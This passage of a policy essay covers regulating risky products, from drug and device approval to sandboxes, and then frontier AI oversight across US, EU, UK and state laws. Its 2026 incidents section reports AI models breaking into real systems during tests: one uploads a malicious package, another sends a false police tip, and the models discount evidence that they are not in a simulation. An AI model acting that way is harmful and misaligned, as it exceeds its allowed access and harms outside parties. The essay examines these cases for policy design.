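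Shavell put the first three into a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. For society, the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Each company knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies.

Under liability, a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued chooses the care that minimises:

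*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A firm that has $50 million, could do $1 billion of damage, and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit takes only as much care as if it could do $25 million of damage. A regulator can require more care, but it has to set one standard for all firms. The best such standard suits a firm of average risk, so it is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

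Regulation is better than liability when companies often escape lawsuits, could not pay damages, or pose similar risks, while liability is better when their risks differ greatly and they can pay. Shavell shows that using both is usually best, unless the fear of lawsuits is so weak that liability adds nothing. When both are used, the regulatory standard should be lower than under regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the minimum.

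The model helps to explain why medicines need approval before sale. A patient whose heart attack was caused by a painkiller may never suspect the drug, so *q* is low. But Shavell mostly assumes that companies know how dangerous their products are. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and companies that underestimate the risk take even less care under liability. With a new technology, both the regulator and the companies may be unaware of the risk, and nobody in the model learns over time.

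### Approval and withdrawal as evidence arrives

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds that learning to its model. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, a firm can pay for tests, whose results gradually raise or lower everyone's estimate of the probability that the product is good. After release, use provides further evidence for free, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

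An ideal planner would set three thresholds for the probability that a product is safe. Before release, the planner would abandon the product if the probability fell below the lowest threshold and release it if the probability rose above the highest. The planner would withdraw a product already on sale if the probability fell below the middle threshold, so a product could stay on the market at a lower probability than it needed to enter. With the figures from the worked example, a month on the market breaks even when the product is 91% likely to be safe. The planner would keep it on sale at somewhat less than 91%, because another month of use reveals more about it and withdrawal is final.

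A firm that earns the same from good and bad products would release everything immediately and withdraw nothing. Regulators can change this by making the firm pay for harm, by ordering withdrawals, or by controlling both release and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues find that the best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm (its spillover). A vaccine has a large spillover because it also protects people who never buy it.

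If there is no spillover, full liability is enough because it makes the firm face the same gains and losses as society. If the spillover is small, the regulator should apply the planner's thresholds for release and withdrawal and use some liability to stop firms from testing too many poor products. If it is large, firms test too little, so the regulator should drop liability and relax both thresholds. This lets a few more bad products through but makes testing worthwhile for more firms.

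American courts have not settled on one approach. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that makers of medical devices with premarket approval were largely protected from lawsuits under state law, and in 2009 that drug companies were not. Henry and colleagues find such protection justified only where the spillover is large.

Several of their assumptions often fail. They assume that test results are public, but the published paper on Vioxx's VIGOR trial omitted three heart attacks. They also assume that withdrawal is free and immediate and that the regulator aims only to improve society's welfare. They acknowledge that research subsidies would weaken the case for leniency and that an industry can capture its regulator.

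Henry and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with practice, including the light certification of aircraft. They note that the 737 MAX was certified only 394 days after its first flight. But a regulator with too few engineers would also certify aircraft lightly, so the match is weak evidence that leniency was the right policy.

Real regulators can err in the other direction. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whom others will judge after learning how a product turned out. This regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. In the worked example, such a delay has no benefit, because the gate is useful only for catching harmful products.

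If evidence comes only from use and a decision is expensive to undo, a regulator may do better to promise not to review the decision later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when this is true in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. By making the promise, the regulator gives up the chance to correct a mistake, but without it companies may hesitate to invest in something they might later have to dismantle.

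### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy instead of one product. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them cannot switch back.

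Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In one numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 13% after ten quiet years and 8% after twenty. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the risk of being stuck with the technology.

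Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it adds 1.8 points, the best path takes almost 60. By their formula, the first sectors adopt the technology sooner in the faster-growing case, after about 9 years instead of 18. But by year 30, only 14% have adopted it, compared with 29% in the slower-growing case.

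Faster growth has this odd effect for two reasons. The possible damage grows with the technology's power, and the distant future becomes so valuable compared with the present that a few years' delay matters little.

This result depends on the damage being larger than the output the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learned only from use, they would learn nothing by waiting, and a few sectors would have to adopt it first. Faster adoption can also be right if rules can prevent misuse.

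The 60-year figure is particularly sensitive to the technology's assumed growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman value a lasting loss by dividing this year's loss by the difference between the 4% discount rate and that growth rate. At 3.8% growth, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, so the lasting loss is 500 times this year's loss. At 2.6% growth, it is 71 times this year's loss.

Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. In the slower-growing example, if the damage in a sector would be four times its output and the firms would bear half of it, the tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output. Few governments know enough to set such taxes, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while the rest wait until a set date.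 They prove that some version of this rule is better than no regulation, though officials would still need a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm.

### The drug lag

Economists have tried since the 1970s to measure the losses caused by requiring approval before release. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) studied the 1962 law that made American companies prove that their drugs worked. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the market fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970.

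Peltzman compared the benefits patients lost from the missing drugs with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. The loss was much larger, and the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the health cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. It also attributes to Peltzman the findings that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and did not reduce the share of ineffective drugs among those that reached the market.

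McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) replied with a critical comment in the same journal. The number of new drugs did fall, but the law is only one possible cause. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. A comparison with Britain, where the rules were looser, can separate some of these causes, because a shortage of easy discoveries would have affected both countries.

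The value Peltzman put on the missing drugs is more doubtful than the count. He inferred it largely from what doctors and patients chose to buy, assuming that they would stop buying drugs they found useless. That assumption is weak if, as Carpenter argues, patients cannot easily judge a drug by trying it.

Critics called both the slowdown in new medicines and the years Americans waited for drugs already on sale in Europe, such as beta-blockers, the "drug lag". The rules may also have changed who developed drugs. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason research became costlier and riskier, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

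Casey Mulligan returned to the question in *Peltzman Revisited*, using two recent cases in which the FDA lowered its barriers. After a 2017 law made it easier to sell generic drugs, more makers entered and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that this discouraged some innovation but benefited consumers by more. The accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Neither case is typical of a new drug, because generics copy medicines that companies have already tested, and few medicines could do as much good in a single month as a vaccine in a pandemic.

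### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, later cut to 10 months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

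In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They compared approval times before and after the change, using every drug with a new active ingredient that the agency had reviewed since 1950 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). After 1992, an unusual number of approvals came in the last two months before a deadline (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval*, 2008).

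Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14% later had a serious safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a major new warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. Vioxx was one of them, and *News Briefs*, in a newsletter for clinicians, also lists the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol.

The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter released the raw figures with a 151-page memo, admitted omitting "four or five" serious warnings, and said the agency had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that the link remained in the revised analysis, but the rate for the other drugs rose from 3% to 5%. That group contained 226 drugs, so about five extra cases would account for the change. With so few cases, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

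Difficult applications, rather than haste, could explain the pattern, as in the later study by Downing and colleagues. But drugs approved after their deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it, even though their reviews took longer still. This makes haste a more likely explanation but does not rule out difficult applications, because reviewers may have let the deadline pass when they had serious doubts and used the time to resolve them.

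Even if haste caused all the extra problems, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. They brought useful drugs to patients more than a year sooner, and Carpenter's team did not estimate the value of that earlier access. An agency could keep most of the benefit by letting reviewers extend a deadline by a month or two when they can name the question they need to answer.

### Different error rates for different diseases

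The FDA's usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated a better threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases. They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost, which in simplified form is:

P(useless) × P(passes if useless) × cost of false approval + P(works) × P(fails if works) × cost of false rejection

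The model sets the relative harms using American data on the death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, which makes the usual threshold too lenient for that disease.

The reasoning is sound, but a threshold of 27.9% would let many useless drugs through. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, about 250 of the 900 useless ones would pass a single trial, instead of 22, and they would make up more than 70% of the drugs that passed. A dying patient might accept those odds, but insurers would pay for many treatments that do nothing, and doctors would learn much less from an approval. The best threshold also depends on how many drugs work, which varies between diseases, and on how one compares a side effect with a death.

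Isakov and colleagues see an advantage in making such judgements explicit, so that patients and others can argue about the numbers. The FDA has moved a little in this direction with draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) is a group of statisticians' response to that guidance. Bayesian methods can make a drug's prior chance of working explicit, but officials still have to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

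### Devices in the United States and Europe

Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because the European Union used to require less evidence than the United States for the same product. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. They used monthly prices and quantities for each stent in individual hospitals to see how doctors' choices changed as the doctors learned about new products.

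The patterns suggested that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. Grennan and Town then used a model of supply and demand to estimate how much testing would maximize the total benefit to buyers and sellers. They could not distinguish American policy from the best policy, but found that the EU would have gained from more testing. An earlier version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* put the possible European gain at 20%. Grennan and Town also estimated that monitoring after release could add to the benefit.

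This is some of the best evidence on how much testing to require, because it includes both the value of information and the losses from delay. But it covers only one kind of device, and the estimate of the best policy depends on the model. American hospitals could also learn from European doctors who had already used a stent, which would not have been possible if Europe had been equally strict. The EU has since tightened its rules.

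Approval can also take longer for the first product of its kind. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first maker of a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the next one. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that this delay uses up 16% to 21% of the time the first maker can expect to have the market to itself. Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs at least 7% of the device's expected lifetime revenue.

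Small firms with little money seem to avoid going first. Their share was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed. The delay may not explain the whole gap, since these firms may also lack the money for pioneering research. Stern traced the delay to uncertainty about the FDA's requirements rather than the novelty of the technology, and found that approval was faster after the agency published clear guidelines. Writing guidelines early is therefore an inexpensive way to help innovators without lowering the standard.

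Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device to a less demanding class. *Regulating the Innovators*, a Cato Institute summary of this research, links the changes to more innovation, lower prices and better safety. Lawsuits may help explain the surprising safety result. A maker that no longer needs premarket approval also loses most of its protection from lawsuits, so it has more reason to prevent harm, as Shavell's model would predict.

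The FDA did not choose these devices at random. It had most reason to relax the rules for devices it already believed to be safe, so applying the results to other devices is risky. The summary's figure of up to $55 billion a year in lost benefits comes from applying the results to 2,500 other types of device.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually with limits on how long the trial lasts and how many customers take part. It is a real-world version of the pilot in the worked example. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, for financial technology firms. A start-up could, for instance, offer a new payment app to a few hundred people before getting a full licence.

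Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, measured how entering the British regulator's sandbox affected fintech firms. The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so they could compare firms that had entered with similar ones that had not yet entered. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

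*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs that other firms in the industry benefited too. By then, 57 countries had sandboxes.

The staggered entry makes the funding result fairly convincing, though the regulator still chose the firms. But investors may have treated admission as the regulator's endorsement, and more money for a firm does not mean that its customers got a safer or better service. To learn whether they did, a regulator would have to record complaints and losses among sandbox customers and compare them with those among customers of similar services outside the sandbox. A sandbox is also a poor test for slow or rare harms, since a loan that looks sound for six months may fail in the next recession.

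### Measured effects and guesses

The studies are generally strongest on things researchers could count, such as months of delay or dollars raised. They are weaker on causes and weakest on the value of products that never existed.

| Effect | What researchers counted | What they had to infer or guess |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs after 1962 | New drugs each year | How much of the fall the law caused, and what the missing drugs were worth |
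| Approvals close to a deadline | Withdrawals and serious warnings | Whether haste caused them |
| Delay for pioneering devices | Months until approval | Lost revenue, and how many small firms gave up |
| Stent testing | Prices and use in hospitals | The best amount of testing |
| Sandboxes | Capital, survival and patents | Whether customers benefited |

Even a well-measured fall in activity can overstate the loss to society. After bank stress tests, for example, smaller banks took over much of the small-business lending that large ones gave up. A drug that one company abandons may reach patients through another. A count of approvals can also understate the loss, because it leaves out products that nobody began to develop.

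A designer can put the counted quantities straight into the calculation. For the rest, working out the value at which the decision would change is better than relying on a single guess. In the worked example, a designer who thinks the irreversible loss would be between 500 and 2,000 can choose full release over the gate without a better estimate, because full release is the better choice throughout that range. If the loss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 50,000, the choice depends almost entirely on the guess. It would then make sense to look for a way to reduce the possible loss, such as a limited release, or to make the gate quicker.

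## Designing oversight of frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are hard to fit into that calculation. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the worst loss a model could cause, and each model is soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and by November its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. A twelve-month review that began in July would have been only a third finished by then.

The United States, the EU and Britain let developers release a frontier model without official approval. China has required a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services since 2023, though the assessment deals mainly with forbidden content. The table shows the main Western rules as of early December 2026.

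| Regime | Status | What is tested, and by whom | Who can block release | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework, final since August 2026 | Hacking ability, by federal agencies | Nobody under the order | None in the order |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Large-scale risks, by the developer | Nobody beforehand, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Continued risk assessment and incident reports |
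| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Compliance with the act, usually by the maker | An outside assessor in some cases, and national authorities after release | Monitoring plan and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, by the developer | Nobody | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
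| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | Nobody | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | Whatever developers agree to, by a government institute | Nobody | None specific to frontier models |

### The American framework

President Donald Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. A draft in May had asked for 90 days of government access, according to Tom's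 Hardware. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The framework covers only one kind of danger. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. They would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Only the participating companies know the details of the White House's framework for testing AI models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to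 "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. But the public could safely know the testing procedure, including how long testers get with a model and what happens when they and the developer disagree.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but it publishes them. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on money from AI developers. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain an advantage over competitors by getting the best models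 first.

The American government has in practice already kept models off the market. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which Forlini says effectively withdrew them from sale. It then worked with the company on the models' security. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. The controls worked like an approval gate, but without a public standard for what Anthropic had to show. A country that says it has no approval gate may therefore still have one, and developers will find it harder to plan for an improvised gate than for a formal one.

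### Government testers in Washington and London

Two government institutes test frontier models by agreement with developers. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers more than the NSA's benchmark. Tom's Hardware describes its core work as evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June the White House was still pressing Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

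This kind of testing can lead companies to fix security flaws. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after evaluations by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). But NIST was reporting partly on its own center's work, and its account does not show how many of the flaws the companies would have found anyway.

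Voluntary access can end suddenly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

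The British government fears that a law would put this access at risk. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal. Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator.

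Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reached a different conclusion in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that AISI is not a regulator. AISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model, and nobody can compel a developer to act if AISI's assessment is less favourable than the company's own. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including no mandatory incident reports, no controls on internal use and no power to halt deployment. It recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international agreement.

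Reynolds's concern is reasonable for a country that hosts few frontier developers and makes up a modest share of their market. But the September request reduced AISI's access even though Britain had no such law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee that access. The EU has passed a law and leading American developers still sell there, though its market is several times larger than Britain's. A cautious first step would be to require incident reports and evidence of testing for models sold in Britain. These duties would burden developers much less than having to wait for permission to release.

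### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from their uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

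A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter assess four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send the Commission a report on each model at about the time of its release, and generally have to bring in independent evaluators. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

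Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will need a conformity assessment before sale to check whether they meet the act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Makers will do most of these assessments themselves. Outside bodies will assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A substantial change will require a new assessment unless the maker described it in the original one. The FDA's change control plans are based on the same idea.

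The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the revised dates are December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that makers need to comply were not ready in time. A legislature that delegates details to standards bodies should therefore expect them to arrive late and decide beforehand what applies until then.

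### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their published framework and issue a report with each new model. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could write weak rules for itself and comply with them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties, since they all take in more than $500 million a year.

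*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and gives officials a role in checking their claims. This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma if officials have the staff to check what they receive. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

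New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but requires faster incident reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*.

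### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing want rules closer to those for medicines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) describes three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and the abilities spread to other developers and users. The paper suggests licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told American senators in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models.

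Carpenter's argument about the FDA's veto strengthens their case. Developers compete to release first, and an expensive safety test can only delay a product that already works. If nobody could sell a model without the test, each company could run it without falling behind the others. The worked example in the previous section also favors testing before release when the possible loss is large and irreversible.

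But Carpenter doubts that the FDA's system would transfer easily. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine how well approval regulation suits frontier models. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, and can ask whether patients live longer. A frontier model has no single use, nothing that corresponds to a dose, and no agreed outcome that would show it works safely. Carpenter and Ezell raise several further problems:

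- The product is hard to define. A model may become more dangerous when someone gives it a new tool or trains it further, and it is unclear which of these changes would create a new product.
- Some of the harms are so poorly understood that nobody can attach probabilities to them. A drug trial can estimate how many patients will have a heart attack, but no trial can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.
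- Harm can spread far beyond the person using the product, whereas most drugs harm only the people who take them.
- Several organisations share responsibility. One company may train the model, another adapt it, and a third connect it to a hospital's records.

These objections are strong against asking a regulator to judge whether a model does more good than harm overall, but weaker against requiring a narrow test before release. The test could be whether a model can break into a specified simulated network without help, which is well defined and observable. AISI already has such tests, and according to Constantin, two OpenAI tools completed the hardest one in five hours.

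A hacking test can show which safeguards a model needs, but not whether the model should be on sale, because the same skill helps people find and repair flaws. A regulator could therefore let a developer release a model that showed this skill only if the developer limited it to verified users and showed that the limit withstood attack. Carpenter and Ezell themselves suggest that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable.

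Licensing would also favour large developers that could afford the process, as drug approval does. Requiring licences only for models with dangerous abilities would exempt most small companies. A threshold based on training computation is easier to apply, because developers know how much they will use before they train a model, but it becomes less useful as they learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

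### The case for monitoring and its obstacles

Real users try far more things than testers can, so some faults will appear only after release. A developer that hosts its own model can record every exchange and correct a fault for all users within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Drug companies lack this ability and depend mostly on voluntary reports.

Privacy is the first obstacle, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them someone is seriously trying to plan an attack. If an automated monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the company's staff would have to read about 100,000 innocent people's private conversations every day to find the 90 real cases.

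A second monitor could check only the flagged conversations. If it also caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 1,080 conversations would remain, including 81 real ones, which is few enough for people to review. In practice the two monitors would probably make some of the same mistakes, so more would remain.

Regulators also see only what developers choose to record and disclose, and developers have reason to look for harm less carefully once a model is earning money. A system like the FDA's Sentinel could partly solve this problem. The regulator could write a query, such as a count of accounts suspended for trying to make weapons, and each developer could run it on its own records and return only the totals. Inspectors would need to check a sample of the underlying records, since a company that defined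 "suspended" narrowly would look safer than its competitors.

Neither method works for models that people download, because the developer receives no record of their use. The British committee notes that Chinese developers release many such models and that Britain has no jurisdiction over them. A regulator could still collect reports from companies that host downloaded models for others, but a careful criminal would avoid this reporting by running the model on a private machine.

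The last obstacle is that many harms are hard to trace to a model. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, and an attacker can divide a task among several models so that each request looks harmless. Investigators who recover an attacker's computer may find records of the models used, so police and security agencies should have a standard way to share what they learn with developers. To detect slow effects on users, such as dependence or false beliefs, developers could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for a few months after each major change. This would provide a comparison group, which products usually lack once they are on sale.

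### Why release may be too late

Requiring approval only at release makes sense if a product does little harm before then. That is mostly true of a drug in a company's laboratory. But AI developers use new models to write code and run experiments, often before anyone outside the company can use them. A model with access to the company's systems could damage them, and thieves could steal its weights as soon as training ended. If the model also speeds up the development of its successor, the regulator may be examining one model while the company is already using the next.

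Most existing rules do little to address the internal use of models before release. The American order offers early access before a model goes to trusted partners, but the developer's staff may have used it for months by then. The EU's act applies mainly to models on the market, although signatories to the code of practice should also assess risks during development. California goes furthest by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

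### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that testing itself could cause harm. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems.

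Anthropic explained its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the set-up error, but also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

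On 9 October Anthropic reported that a wider search had found more cases of Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during both tests and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

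Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat but makes the tests less realistic, and a model may notice the missing internet and realise that it is being tested. Simulated attacks on banks avoid this problem by using live systems, with the bank's agreement and with staff who can stop the test. AI developers could build a convincing copy of part of the internet, or test on live systems whose owners have given permission. In either case, the network should block all other connections by default, so that safety does not depend on what anyone told the model.

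These incidents also expose a weakness in California's reporting rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that show greatly increased risk. A model that breaks into a company by mistake but injures nobody probably does not qualify. As with driverless cars, regulators should hear about near misses too. A simple rule would require a report whenever a model acts on an outside system without the system owner's permission, whether or not the model is on sale.

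### METR's review of Anthropic

If much of the risk arises inside a company, a regulator needs someone to look there regularly. For example, the evaluation organisation METR used internal data from Anthropic to assess how fast the company's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

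METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment was published, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders could now compare the company's judgement with another based on some of the same data, though the timing does not show that METR's review caused the announcement.

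Like a bank stress test, the review was meant to learn about risk, and the company did not need to pass it to stay in business. Unlike in a stress test, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and decided what the public could see. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors speed up their own research. That concern is legitimate, and publishing such evidence could itself increase the risk, but without it readers have to take METR's conclusion on trust. A regulator with secure facilities could receive the full version and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

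### A worked design for one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it will run on its own servers, and it expects people to use the model 100 million times a day. Early results suggest the model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. A regulator has the power to delay or restrict the new model. The figures below are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to set its own.

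The regulator and the developer begin by listing the harms that matter and choosing a test for each before they see any results.

| Harm | Test before release | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Help with serious cyberattacks | Simulated networks of increasing difficulty | Whether only verified security professionals get the full ability |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Experts try to get useful help, including by defeating the safeguards | Whether the safeguards are strong enough for public use |
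| Harmful actions by the model itself | Long tasks in a sealed environment, with tempting shortcuts | How much access the model may have to real systems |
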